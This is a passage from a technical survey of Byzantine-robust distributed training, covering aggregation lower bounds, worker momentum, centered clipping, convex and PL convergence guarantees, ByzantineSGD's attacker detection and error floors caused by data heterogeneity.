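- Six workers are Byzantine, and the 94 honest ones always send w, so the loss is lowest at w = 0. In each round, the Byzantine workers draw a random number from the distribution of outliers in the all-honest scenario. That many of them send w − 100, and the others send w.

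The server receives about one outlier per round in both scenarios. The imitation fails only if the Byzantine workers draw a number above six, which happens in fewer than one round in 10,000. A server that ignores who sent what can't tell the scenarios apart, so in at least one of them it ends up, on average, at least 0.5 from the minimum.

Karimireddy and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove a result about every *permutation-invariant* method, meaning one whose output stays the same if the workers' names are reshuffled in each round. If there are enough workers relative to the logarithm of the number of rounds, any such method can end with a loss above the minimum by an amount proportional to (b/n)σ²/μ. The losses in the construction are quadratics, so this gap can remain even when the problem is smooth and strongly convex. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the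 geometric median and Krum are all permutation-invariant.

A server that tracks workers' identities can tell the two scenarios apart over many rounds. When everyone is honest, the outliers come from all 100 workers, while in the other scenario they always come from the same six. The server can use this difference only if the set of Byzantine workers stays fixed. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their lower bound applies to every algorithm if the set can change from round to round, as in the model of Chen and colleagues.

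Noise can also make some aggregation rules inaccurate when nobody attacks. Suppose honest gradients follow a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. Their mean is 1.5 but their median is about 1.26, and adding workers does not close the gap. Karimireddy and colleagues showed a similar failure on handwritten digits. They made each class of digit half as common as the one before, spread the data evenly over 16 honest workers, and had each worker compute its gradient from one image at a time. Most gradients in a round then came from the two most common classes. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of those two classes in the data. The trimmed mean was not limited to that level.

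### Worker momentum

The server doesn't have to keep records of every worker, because the workers can average their own gradients over time. In *worker momentum*, each honest worker i keeps a vector mᵢ, updates it in every round by

mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ,

where gᵢ is its latest gradient, and sends mᵢ instead of gᵢ. The server applies its usual aggregation rule to these vectors.

If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging reduces its variance from σ² to σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is about 5% of σ² for β = 0.9 and 0.5% for β = 0.99. The honest vectors move closer together, so Byzantine workers must send vectors closer to them to avoid detection. In the example with 100 workers and β = 0.99, honest workers would all send something near w − 1 in the first scenario, with a typical deviation of 0.7, and roughly w in the second. The server could easily tell the two scenarios apart.

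The drawback is that mᵢ contains gradients from earlier models. With β = 0.9, the gradients in it are nine rounds old on average. If the loss is x² and the model moves by 0.01 per round, the gradient changes by 0.02 per round, and mᵢ lags behind the current gradient by 0.18.

This is where the proofs use smoothness a second time. In one round the model moves by γ‖R‖, so the gradient of an L-smooth loss changes by at most Lγ‖R‖. If no recent update was longer than ‖R‖, the total lag is at most

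βLγ‖R‖ / (1 − β).

Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lγ, which keeps the lag below an eighth of the update's length. Without smoothness, short steps do not guarantee a small lag. The gradient of the loss |x|, for example, jumps from 1 to −1 when the model crosses zero from the right. With β = 0.9, momentum built up on the right still has the wrong sign after six gradients from the left, however small the steps are.

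The server can now reduce noise and lag together. If γ and 1 − β both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, the noise left in the momentum vectors goes to zero over a long run, while the lag remains a small fraction of the update. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient then falls in proportion to

σ√((1 + b)/(nT)),

leaving out constants that depend on the loss and the aggregation rule. There is no floor, although they assume that all honest workers draw data from the same distribution, so G = B = 0. Five Byzantine workers among 25 would multiply the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy by about six, if the constants stayed the same. The proof requires the loss to be smooth but not convex, whereas an earlier method by Alistarh and colleagues, which also used the workers' history, was limited to convex losses.

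The result holds for any aggregation rule whose squared error is at most c · (b/n) times the typical squared distance between honest vectors, for some constant c. The median and Krum don't qualify, since their error can be nonzero even when b = 0. Farhadkhani and colleagues later proved convergence with worker momentum under a broader criterion that the median and an adapted version of Krum meet.

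Karimireddy and colleagues also propose a rule that qualifies, called *centered clipping*. It resembles the Huber-type rule in the last section, but it starts from the previous round's result and shortens long differences to a length τ that the server sets in advance. Its proof covers at most 10% Byzantine workers and gives c = 4,000. At 10%, the bound allows a squared error 400 times the squared distance between honest vectors, so the guarantee is hardly useful. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these constants.

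### The first experiments with momentum

To test the method, Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used 25 workers with 32 images per gradient and trained for 100 passes over the data. Five workers were Byzantine in most runs, and 11 were in the runs with the inner-product manipulation attack. The other attacks were flipping the labels of the training images, flipping bits in the messages, and "a little is enough", which shifts the false vectors by an amount small enough to pass as noise.

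Without momentum, every rule lost significant accuracy to the "a little is enough" attack, including centered clipping, which stores its own past results but not which worker sent what. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate for all the rules, and it helped most against this attack and inner-product manipulation. Under both attacks, centered clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers.

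These results are better than the theory can explain. The runs had 20% or 44% Byzantine workers, above the 10% that the proof for centered clipping allows, and ResNet-20 has ReLU units, so its loss is not L-smooth. The experiments support the idea that averaging over time exposes consistent attacks, but they don't test the theorem under its assumptions.

### Smoother losses allow faster training

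Karimireddy and colleagues also analyse a version of momentum that corrects for the lag. Each worker computes its gradient twice on the same sample, at the new model w and at the previous model w′, and updates its vector by

mᵢ ← gᵢ(w) + β(mᵢ − gᵢ(w′)).

This method keeps the old momentum's deviation from the old gradient, but replaces the old gradient itself with the new one. After T rounds, the average squared gradient norm then falls in proportion to 1/T^(2/3), instead of 1/√T with ordinary momentum. Halving the gradient norm therefore takes eight times as many rounds, instead of sixteen.

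The faster method requires a stronger kind of smoothness. Its correction helps only if gradients on the same sample change little between w′ and w, so the proof assumes a bound on the mean square of that change. A smooth average loss F does not guarantee this bound. For example, suppose each sample is a number a drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with loss |w − a|. Each sample's gradient jumps at w = a, but the jumps occur at different places, so F is smooth with L = 2. The basic proof and the proof for ordinary momentum apply to this F, but the faster method's assumption fails.

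Li and colleagues combine the same correction with double averaging, in which each worker also averages its momentum vectors over time. For β close to 1, this roughly halves the variance that ordinary momentum leaves. Workers also compress their messages by sending only the largest entries of each change. The corrected version again needs on the order of 1/ε³ rounds to reach a gradient norm of ε, compared with 1/ε⁴ without the correction. For the corrected version, they assume that the gradient on every individual sample is Lipschitz, which rules out the single ReLU unit discussed earlier. With heterogeneous data, both versions still have a floor proportional to κG².

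### Momentum when workers hold different data

Averaging over time can't remove heterogeneity, because a worker with unusual data has an unusual gradient in every round. Allouah and colleagues had already shown this for B = 0. Ruan and colleagues extend the analysis to noisy gradients with any B, provided κB² is small enough. Momentum again eliminates the part of the floor due to σ² and leaves the part due to G². Up to constant factors, the remaining floor is κG²/(1 − κB²), the same as with exact gradients.

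The hidden constants are large, however. The table compares the two bounds using the constants from the proofs.

| | Without momentum, small steps | With worker momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Proven floor | κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²) | 56κG² / (1 − 56κB²) |
| Condition | κB² < 1 | κB² < 1/56 |
| Floor for κ = 0.5, G = 0.2, B = 0, σ = 2 | 2.02 | 1.12 |

When B = 0, the proven floor is lower with momentum only if σ² is more than 55 times G². The momentum theorem also has a much stricter condition on B. If three of 20 workers are Byzantine, κ is at least 3/14 for every rule, so B² must be below 1/12. That excludes even the pair of losses x² and 3x², for which B² is 1/4. Ruan and colleagues note that other parameter choices would relax the limit on κB² to 1/28 when the step size is constant, but this is still far from 1.

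One can check whether the floors are real by constructing problems on which training gets stuck. Take two honest workers with losses x²/2 + Gx and x²/2 − Gx, so that F is x²/2 and B = 0. Their gradients are x + G and x − G, each a distance G from the mean x. Suppose there are no Byzantine workers, but the aggregation rule always returns x − √κ·G, which differs from the mean by the most the robustness coefficient permits. Gradient descent then settles at x = √κ·G, where the squared gradient is exactly κG², so no proof can lower the basic proof's floor under the same assumptions. With κ = 0.5 and G = 0.2, this floor is 0.02. Momentum does not help, because the two workers' momentum vectors end up as far apart as their gradients.

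A similar construction applies to gradient noise. Two workers with the same loss each add σ or −σ to their gradients by independent coin flips. When the signs agree, the aggregation rule returns the exact mean. When they differ, it shifts its output by √κ·σ in a fixed direction. This happens half the time, so the average shift is √κ·σ/2, and SGD without momentum settles where the squared gradient is about κσ²/4, a quarter of the upper bound.

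The lower bounds match the upper bounds in how they depend on κ, σ, G and B, but not in their constants. For momentum with B = 0, the true worst case could be anywhere from κG² to 56κG². The constructions also rely on a rule designed to make the worst error that its κ allows. They prove that no analysis based on κ alone can give a lower floor, but the trimmed mean or another real rule might do better. Proving a floor for every algorithm requires a different argument.

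Ruan and colleagues also ran experiments that separate noise from heterogeneity. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units to recognise handwritten digits on 17 workers, using Krum and its multi-vector version, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. They varied heterogeneity by giving workers either similar or very different mixes of digits, and noise by computing gradients from either 64 images or one. The baseline was momentum SGD that averaged only the honest workers.

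| Setting, no attackers | Without momentum | With momentum (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Different data, 64 images per gradient | Clearly worse than the baseline | About the same as without momentum |
| Similar data, one image per gradient | Much worse than the baseline | Close to the baseline |
| Different data, one image per gradient | Worse than with momentum | Still worse than the baseline |

The theory predicts this pattern. It persisted when the workers held different data and computed each gradient from one image, with four of the 17 workers Byzantine. The Byzantine workers flipped labels, reversed the signs of their gradients or used the "a little is enough" attack. Momentum reduced the error under all three attacks, but never to the level of the baseline. The results were similar for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with four images per gradient and data that differed moderately between workers.

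The match is only qualitative. The theorem sets β = 1 − 36γL, but a network with ReLU units has no L, so the experiments used β = 0.9 for the digits and five values between 0.5 and 0.9 for the photographs. They also used several initial step sizes, and the results reported for the photographs are the best final ones. A server under attack may not be able to pick the best model, because it would need a trustworthy way to compare them.

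## What more can be proved when the loss is convex?

The floors in the last section apply to the gradient. If the loss is strongly convex or satisfies the PL condition, they become floors on the loss. Training also reaches the floor sooner, and the guarantee covers the final model instead of an average over all rounds.

### From a small gradient to a low loss

The last section showed that with exact gradients and steps of at most 1/L, each step from w to v satisfies

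F(v) ≤ F(w) − (γ/2)(1 − κB²)‖∇F(w)‖² + (γ/2)κG².

Replacing ‖∇F(w)‖² with its lower bound under PL, 2μ(F(w) − F\*), and subtracting F\* from both sides gives

F(v) − F\* ≤ (1 − γμ(1 − κB²))(F(w) − F\*) + (γ/2)κG².

If κB² is below 1, each step shrinks the excess loss by a constant factor and then adds a constant amount. After many steps the excess loss is therefore at most

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²)),

which is the floor on the squared gradient divided by 2μ.

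In the earlier example, κ was 0.5, G was 0.2, B was 0, L was 10 and the initial gap was 1. If μ is 1, the floor on the excess loss is 0.01, and the part of the bound that comes from the starting point falls to that level after 44 rounds. The corresponding part of the non-convex bound took 1,000 rounds to fall to its own floor. But if μ is 0.01, the floor on the excess loss is 1, which equals the initial gap, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any progress.

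A one-dimensional example shows that this dependence on μ is real. Let F be μx²/2, and suppose attackers shift the server's vector by 0.1 in every round, so that the server uses μx − 0.1 instead of the true gradient μx. The model settles at x = 0.1/μ, where this vector is zero. With μ = 1, it ends up 0.1 from the optimum with an excess loss of 0.005, while with μ = 0.01 the distance is 10 and the excess loss is 0.5. The true gradient is 0.1 in both cases, so the two models would count as equally good if judged only by their gradients.

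Convexity offers even less protection when the loss is not strongly convex. The function 0.05√(1 + x²) is convex and smooth, with its minimum at zero, but its gradient always has magnitude below 0.05. Attackers who can shift the server's vector by 0.1 can therefore push the model to the right in every round, so the loss grows without limit.

They can't do this if the server keeps the model in a bounded region. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so for a minimum w\*

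F(w) − F\* ≤ ⟨∇F(w), w − w\*⟩ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ · ‖w − w\*‖.

A gradient of length 0.1 therefore allows an excess loss of at most 1 if the model is within distance 10 of the minimum. A bounded region can also limit the excess loss when curvature is low. For example, 0.01x²/2 never exceeds 0.005 if x stays between −1 and 1. Many convex analyses therefore include a *projection*, in which the server moves the model back to the nearest point in the region whenever a step leaves it. The region has to contain a good model, so choosing it requires some prior knowledge.

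Strong convexity also speeds up training without a server, where each machine keeps its own model and exchanges it with its neighbours. Most of the earlier analyses compared in *On the Geometric Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization Algorithms* (Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram, 2023) assumed convex losses with bounded gradients and shrinking steps. They proved that the models eventually approach a neighbourhood of the optimum, but gave no rate. With strongly convex losses and constant steps, Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram prove that the distance to such a neighbourhood shrinks by a constant factor per round. In exchange, the honest machines' models end up only close to each other, not identical. The paper also drops the assumption of bounded gradients, which no strongly convex function satisfies on an unbounded domain.

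### Geometric medians and strong convexity

Several early theorems about robust aggregation assumed strong convexity. Chen and colleagues chose full gradient descent over SGD because phones communicate slowly and full gradient descent needs fewer rounds. On strongly convex losses, SGD's error falls only in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, while the error of full gradient descent shrinks by a constant factor per round.

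In their method, the server divides the workers into k fixed batches, averages the gradients within each batch, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. One Byzantine worker can corrupt its whole batch's average, so if there are b Byzantine workers, k must be more than 2b. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, 20 batches of five are too few because the attackers could corrupt half of them. With 25 batches of four, at least 15 contain only honest workers.

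All N data points come from one distribution, divided evenly between the workers, and F is the expected loss on a new point from that distribution. The proof makes four assumptions:

- F is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth.
- At the best parameters w\*, the gradient on a random data point has light tails in every direction. Precisely, it is *sub-exponential*, so the probability of a large value falls at least exponentially with its size.
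- As the model moves from w\* to any other w, the gradient on a random data point changes by an amount that depends on the point. The deviation of this change from its mean, divided by ‖w − w\*‖, is also sub-exponential.
- With high probability, the gradient averaged over a set of data points is Lipschitz, possibly with a larger constant than L.

The proof also requires a bounded parameter region, though the region may be very large.

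The assumptions about individual data points are necessary because the workers use the same data in every round. Attackers who know the data can steer the model to a point where the honest workers' samples happen to be misleading. The proof must therefore show that the gradients are probably accurate everywhere at once, not just at any one point chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues do this by covering the region with a finite set of points and bounding the error at each one. The Lipschitz assumptions extend the bound to the points in between, so the statistical argument relies on smoothness as well as the descent argument does.

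The resulting error has the form ξ₁ + ξ₂‖w − w\*‖, where ξ₁ and ξ₂ shrink as the batches contain more data. Strong convexity makes the norm of the true gradient at least μ‖w − w\*‖, so the gradient outweighs the second term of the error if ξ₂ is small enough. With the paper's step size of μ/(2L²), the proof requires ξ₂ to be below roughly μ/4. If ξ₂ is much smaller than that, the model converges to within about 4ξ₁/μ of w\*, so the bound again depends on 1/μ.

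For a model with d parameters, the final distance is of order √(dk/N), and training takes a number of rounds proportional to log N. Plain averaging without attackers achieves √(d/N), so with k = 25 batches the guaranteed distance is about five times as large, ignoring constants. Chen and colleagues suspect that part of this increase is an artefact of their proof. They check all four assumptions for linear regression with independent Gaussian inputs and noise, where F is ½‖w − w\*‖² + ½. The condition number is then 1, the easiest possible case.

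With a condition number of 100, the reduction in distance that the proof guarantees is at most 0.00125% per round. The following year, Yin and colleagues published a proof with steps of 1/L that guarantees a reduction of about 1% per round.

### The same defence under three assumptions

Yin and colleagues analyse gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean for strongly convex, convex and non-convex losses, which shows what each assumption adds. They too assume that all data come from one distribution, that the loss on every data point is smooth, and that the server projects the model onto a bounded region. Their analysis of the median also requires each data point's gradient to have bounded variance and skewness, while the trimmed mean needs the stricter condition that every entry of the gradient is sub-exponential.

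Let δ be the proven bound on the error of the aggregated gradient at every w in the region. The example in the table uses δ = 0.01, L = 1, μ = 0.1, a starting distance of 10 from the optimum and an initial loss gap of 5.

| Assumption on F | Quantity bounded | Bound | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ-strongly convex | Distance of the final model from w\* | 4δ/μ | Proportional to (L/μ) log(1/δ) | 0.4 after about 43 rounds |
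| Convex | Excess loss of the final model | About 16δ times the starting distance | Proportional to L/δ | 1.6 after 1,000 rounds |
| Smooth only | Shortest gradient in any round | √2 · δ | Proportional to L/δ² | 0.014 after 100,000 rounds |

In the strongly convex case, a distance of 0.4 implies an excess loss of at most 0.08. The smoothness-only theorem doesn't bound the loss or identify the round with the shortest gradient. The server can approximate that round by choosing the one with the shortest aggregated gradient. Since the aggregated gradient is always within δ of the true gradient, the chosen model's true gradient is at most about 3.4δ long.

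The non-convex theorem also requires a region that may not exist. The region must contain a ball around the starting point whose radius is 2(M + δ)/δ² times the initial loss gap, where M is the largest gradient norm in the region. But enlarging the region can also increase M, which then requires an even larger region. The theorem therefore excludes some of the simplest smooth losses, such as μx²/2, for which no region is large enough unless the gradient at the starting point is already shorter than δ. In the convex case, a ball around w\* is enough if its radius is twice the distance from w\* to the starting point.

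The size of δ depends on the amount of data per worker, s. For a fixed number of parameters and with logarithmic factors left out, the trimmed mean achieves

δ ≈ (b/n)/√s + 1/√(ns).

One worker's gradient has a typical error of 1/√s. The second term is what remains of that error after averaging over n workers, and the first is the bias that Byzantine workers can add. With 100 workers and 10,000 data points each, the second term is 0.001. Ten Byzantine workers make the first term 0.001 as well, so the attack reduces accuracy about as much as the limited data do. The corresponding first term for Chen and colleagues is √(b/n)/√s, or about 0.003.

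A worst-case analysis based on κ would also give √(b/n), because κ limits the squared error and is at least b/(n − 2b). Yin and colleagues improve on this by using more than the variance of the honest gradients. If these gradients are rarely far from their mean, a Byzantine worker must also send a value close to that mean, or the rule will discard or ignore it.

The median has an additional error of order 1/s, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Averaging over more data makes each worker's gradient less skewed, so this term becomes negligible once each worker has at least about as many data points as there are workers. But with the median, the server doesn't need to know how many workers are Byzantine.

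Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on strongly convex losses. They use the example of estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution, which is the same as minimising the expected squared distance to a random point. For any algorithm, the error on this problem is at least of order (b/n)/√s + √(d/(ns)) with constant probability. The trimmed mean matches this bound except for logarithmic factors and its dependence on d. More data per worker reduces this error, which further training can't remove.

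For some convex losses, the workers need to communicate only once. Each trains a model on its own data and sends it to the server, which takes the coordinate-wise median of the models. Yin and colleagues prove, only for convex quadratic losses, that this is as accurate as repeated gradient steps with the median. Without convexity, taking the median of the models can fail. In the two-weight network, the models (2, 0.5), (0.5, 2) and (−1, −1) all have zero loss, but their coordinate-wise median, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.56.

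Their experiments include a convex case, logistic regression on handwritten digits, with 40 workers. Two of the workers computed gradients from wrong labels, with each digit y relabelled as 9 − y. This lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

### Catching attackers by their running totals

To reach an excess loss of ε, robust aggregation with full gradients needs about 1/ε² samples per worker in each round to make the gradients accurate enough, and at least about 1/ε rounds. ByzantineSGD, by Alistarh and colleagues, avoids most of this computation by having each worker compute the gradient of only one sample per round. The server looks for attackers by comparing workers' totals over many rounds, since honest errors mostly cancel over time and persistent attacks don't.

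The method assumes that honest gradients are correct on average and never deviate from the true gradient by more than a known V. All honest workers draw samples from the same distribution, and the set of Byzantine workers stays fixed. The server keeps the model within a distance D of its starting point w₁. If worker i sends gᵢ,ₜ in round t, the server keeps two running sums for that worker:

- Bᵢ, the sum of the vectors gᵢ,ₜ.
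- Aᵢ, the sum of the numbers ⟨gᵢ,ₜ, wₜ − w₁⟩, which depend on where the model was when the worker sent each vector.

In each round, the server finds the median of the numbers Aᵢ. It also picks a reference sum, which is one of the Bᵢ that lies close to more than half of them, and picks a reference gradient from the latest gradients in the same way. It then permanently excludes any worker whose Aᵢ is more than 4DV√(TC) from the median, whose Bᵢ is more than 4V√(TC) from the reference sum, or whose latest gradient is more than 4V from the reference gradient. Here T is the planned number of rounds, and C is a logarithmic factor that makes it unlikely that any honest worker is ever excluded. Finally, the server adds up the gradients of the remaining workers, divides by n and takes a projected step.

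The thresholds grow in proportion to √T, like the sum of independent errors, while a constant push adds up in proportion to T. With 100 workers, V = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the threshold for Bᵢ is about 1,840 over 10,000 rounds, which allows an average push of 0.18 per round. Over a million rounds, the threshold is about 20,300, which allows an average of only 0.02.

A worker can still avoid detection, so the proof has to limit the harm it does. The relevant measure of harm is the sum over rounds of

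⟨gᵢ,ₜ − ∇F(wₜ), wₜ − w\*⟩,

which the server can't compute because it knows neither the true gradients nor w\*. But wₜ − w\* is the sum of wₜ − w₁, which the server knows, and w₁ − w\*, which stays the same in every round. The first part of the harm is therefore the error in Aᵢ. The second is the error in Bᵢ multiplied by a fixed vector of length at most D. A worker that passes both tests does total harm of at most 16DV√(TC), even if the server excludes it later. Averaged over T rounds, this goes to zero.

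Both sums are necessary. A Byzantine worker could always push the model away from its starting point, to the right when the model is right of that point and to the left when it is left of it. These pushes can cancel in Bᵢ, but they all have the same sign in Aᵢ. The third test stops a worker from sending a very large vector in a single round.

The proof uses convexity in two places. First, it needs the inequality

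⟨∇F(wₜ), wₜ − w\*⟩ ≥ F(wₜ) − F\*,

which turns a bound on inner products into a bound on the loss. PL is not enough for this. The non-convex PL function x² + 3sin²(x) has a loss of 6.5 at x = 2, but its gradient there times the distance to the minimum is only 3.5. Second, the method returns the average of the models from all rounds, and convexity ensures that the loss of this average is no higher than the average of their losses.

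Only F has to be convex, not the loss on each sample. For example, if half the samples have loss 3w² and the other half −w², the average is w², which is convex. Each sample's gradient differs from the average gradient by 4|w|, so the noise is bounded as long as w is.

For smooth F, Alistarh and colleagues prove that the excess loss after T rounds is at most of the order of

LD²/T + DV/√(nT) + (b/n)DV/√T,

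apart from logarithmic factors. The first two terms also appear for ordinary SGD, and the third is the cost of Byzantine workers. With L, D and V set to 1, the number of rounds needed for an excess loss of ε is about

1/ε + 1/(ε²n) + (b/n)²/ε².

For ε = 0.01 and 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, this is 300 rounds, or 300 gradients per worker. Computing accurate gradients in every round would take about a million per worker. Both figures omit constants and logarithms, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

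If F is also strongly convex, the server can run the method repeatedly, halving D each time. The last two terms in the number of rounds then become 1/(μεn) and (b/n)²/(με), which grow as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The lower bound almost matches the upper bound. Suppose F is either εw/D or −εw/D on the interval from −D to D, so an algorithm has to learn the sign of the slope to get within ε of the lowest loss. Over T rounds, one honest worker's gradients in the two cases differ by about 2ε√T/(DV) standard deviations. Byzantine workers can make the two cases look the same if this difference is at most on the order of b/n. Any algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of (b/n)²D²V²/ε² rounds, however many workers there are. If 10% of workers are Byzantine, this term exceeds the sampling term once there are more than about 100 workers, and adding more no longer speeds up training much.

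ByzantineSGD thus removes the error floor caused by gradient noise, as worker momentum does, but the server has to store a vector the size of the model for each worker. The same researchers and a colleague later adapted the method to non-convex losses.

### What PL gives without convexity

The one-step argument at the start of this section uses PL but not convexity. Ruan and colleagues extend it to noisy gradients and any B, with steps that stay constant for the first half of training and then shrink in proportion to 1/t. The expected excess loss of the final model then has a floor of order

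κ(σ² + G²) / (μ(1 − κB²))

without momentum, provided κB² is below 1. Worker momentum removes σ² from this expression but requires a smaller κB². The part of the error that disappears with training falls in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for the squared gradient without PL. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred.

Assuming strong convexity instead of PL would not lower the part of the floor due to G². If x²/2 becomes μx²/2 in the last section's example of two honest workers with different data, gradient descent settles √κ·G/μ from the optimum, where the excess loss is κG²/(2μ), exactly the bound for B = 0. The lower bounds of Ruan and colleagues for general B and for noisy gradients also apply to the excess loss, with the same division by μ.

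Unlike PL, strong convexity limits how far attackers can move the parameters. If the loss is f(x, y) = x², for example, attackers who add a small error in the y direction can move the model as far as they like along the line of minima without raising the loss. Neural networks with the same training loss can give different answers on new inputs, so attackers could use this freedom to choose among them.

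Such drift also makes it harder to apply the results about neural networks. For very wide networks, Liu and colleagues' proof covers only a ball around the starting point. Ordinary gradient descent stays inside this ball because its steps get shorter as the loss falls. A Byzantine error doesn't have to shrink, so the model can keep moving after the loss is low and may eventually leave the ball. Ruan and colleagues' theorems avoid this problem only by assuming, unrealistically, that PL holds everywhere.

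Where training starts can matter as much as width. In the two-weight network, the squared gradient norm is 4(u² + v²) times the loss, so PL holds with μ = 2r² at every point at least r from the origin. Suppose attackers can shift the server's vector by up to 0.1 in any direction. If training starts at (0.5, 0.5) and takes short steps, the true gradient is larger than the error until the loss is about 0.001. If it starts at (0.03, 0.03), the gradient's norm is only 0.085, so attackers can cancel the gradient and keep the loss at 0.998.

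## Which error remains even when the loss is convex and smooth?

Convexity turns the floor on the gradient into a floor on the loss, but the part due to G², the disagreement between honest workers' gradients, remains. The examples in which Ruan and colleagues get training stuck at this floor use aggregation rules designed to make large errors, but no algorithm can avoid it, because Byzantine workers can behave exactly like honest workers with unusual data. The best model then depends on which workers are honest, and the server cannot determine this.

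### Ten workers and two possible answers

Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter x, and the server knows that two of them are Byzantine. Eight workers report the loss x²/2, and two report (x − 1)²/2.

- If the two are Byzantine, F is x²/2, and the best model is x = 0.
- If the two are honest, two of the other eight are Byzantine. Six honest workers then have the loss x²/2 and two have (x − 1)²/2, so the best model is x = 0.25.

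The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it returns the same model. The two optima are 0.25 apart, so any model is at least 0.125 away from one of them.

These losses are perfectly conditioned, with L = μ = 1. The workers have also reported them in full, so further rounds or records of who sent what would not help. More data per worker lowers the error floors of Yin and colleagues but not this error, because the workers' losses would differ even with unlimited data. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help either, since its expected distances from the two optima still add up to at least 0.25.

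If the two unusual workers are honest, the honest gradients are x for six workers and x − 1 for two. Their average squared distance from the mean, x − 0.25, is 0.1875, so G² = 0.1875 and B = 0. The best compromise, x = 0.125, has a squared gradient of 0.0156 in both cases. Repeating the calculation for any n and b gives

(G²/4) · b/(n − 2b),

which is 0.0156 for these numbers.

The ratio b/(n − 2b) is also the smallest possible robustness coefficient, and the argument for it was similar. The floor here is a quarter of what that coefficient would give, because a rule with a finite κ must return exactly what the eight workers sent. A server without this restriction can return a point halfway to the other answer, which halves the worst distance and quarters its square.

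Changing the optimiser doesn't remove the error if the aggregation rule stays the same. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two problems with different minima for which a robust aggregation rule can return the same vector in every round. Any training method that relies on this rule then produces the same model for both problems.

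### When workers also differ in curvature

In the ten-worker example, all losses have the same curvature, so B is zero. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a bound for any B. Suppose F is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, and the heterogeneity assumption holds with constants G and B. An algorithm can then guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

b/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (G²/(8μ)) · b/(n − (2 + B²)b).

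The PL condition then gives a lower bound of (G²/4) · b/(n − (2 + B²)b) on the squared gradient. The same bound applies to guarantees for smooth non-convex losses, because a guarantee that covers all smooth losses must cover these convex ones too.

The condition on b/n lowers the breakdown point, the fraction of Byzantine workers beyond which no guarantee is possible, from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²). With two Byzantine workers among ten, the factor b/(n − (2 + B²)b) is 1/3 for B² = 0, 1/2 for B² = 1 and 1 for B² = 2. At B² = 3 the denominator is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

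A simplified version of the paper's construction shows why. Let six of the ten workers have a constant loss, two have x²/2, and two have (x − z)²/2 for some number z. Either of the two pairs may be Byzantine, so the best model is either 0 or z. The other six workers' gradients can't help determine which, because they are zero everywhere. In both cases G is zero, because every honest gradient vanishes at the best model, and B² is 3. Since z can be any number, the error is unbounded. The original proof gives the six workers a nearly flat loss instead of a constant one.

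The server fails here even though 80% of the workers are honest, because only two honest workers have data relevant to x, and two workers are Byzantine.

For B below this limit, the error bound from the basic convergence proof is within a factor of four of the lower bound, provided the aggregation rule has the smallest possible κ. Known rules do not reach this κ. For example, the coefficient proven for the Huber-type rule guarantees convergence only if b/n is below 1/(3 + 2B²). For B = 1 this threshold is 1/5, while the lower bound allows up to 1/3.

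### Least squares and badly conditioned problems

Earlier lower bounds assumed B = 0, which made the breakdown point 1/2. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even for least squares. Let two honest workers fit a line through the origin with slope θ, each using one data point. One worker has input 1 and target 0, so its loss is θ²/2. The other has input 0 and target 1, so its loss is 1/2 whatever θ is. Their gradients are θ and 0, and each lies |θ|/2 from the mean. No constant G bounds this distance for every θ, so B = 0 fails, but the weaker assumption holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

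Restricting θ to a bounded region could keep B = 0, but might require a very large G. Allouah and colleagues estimated the constants numerically for logistic regression on handwritten digits and found that the error bound based on G alone was far larger than the one based on G and B.

For convex losses, curvature limits both constants. If F satisfies PL with constant μ and every honest worker's loss is convex and smooth with constant at most L, Allouah and colleagues prove that the heterogeneity assumption holds with

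G² = 2 · (average of ‖∇Fᵢ(w\*)‖² over the honest workers) and B² = 2L/μ − 1,

where w\* is the best model. G therefore depends only on how much the workers disagree at the optimum. If the same model minimises every honest loss, G is zero and the floor disappears, as long as b/n stays below the breakdown point.

Gaucher and colleagues use a slightly smaller bound for strongly convex F, 2(L/μ − 1), which gives a breakdown point of μ/(2L). Doubling the condition number L/μ therefore halves the fraction of Byzantine workers for which the theory can give a guarantee.

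This is a worst case, because a large condition number doesn't necessarily make B large. If every honest worker has the loss x² + 100y², the condition number is 100 but B is zero. B becomes large when the low curvature of F comes from data that few workers hold. Suppose every honest worker's loss contains x²/2, but only 1% of them also have the term y²/2. Then F is x²/2 + y²/200. Its condition number is again 100, but B² is 99 and the breakdown point is about 1%. For example, y might be a parameter for a word that only 1% of phone users type. A similar number of Byzantine phones could send false gradients for y, and the server could not tell which group was honest.

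Allouah and colleagues also looked for an early breakdown in practice. They trained logistic regression with ten honest workers, each holding images of only one digit, and added between one and nine Byzantine workers that flipped the signs of their gradients. The server used the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, each after nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which would be the theoretical breakdown point for B² = 2.

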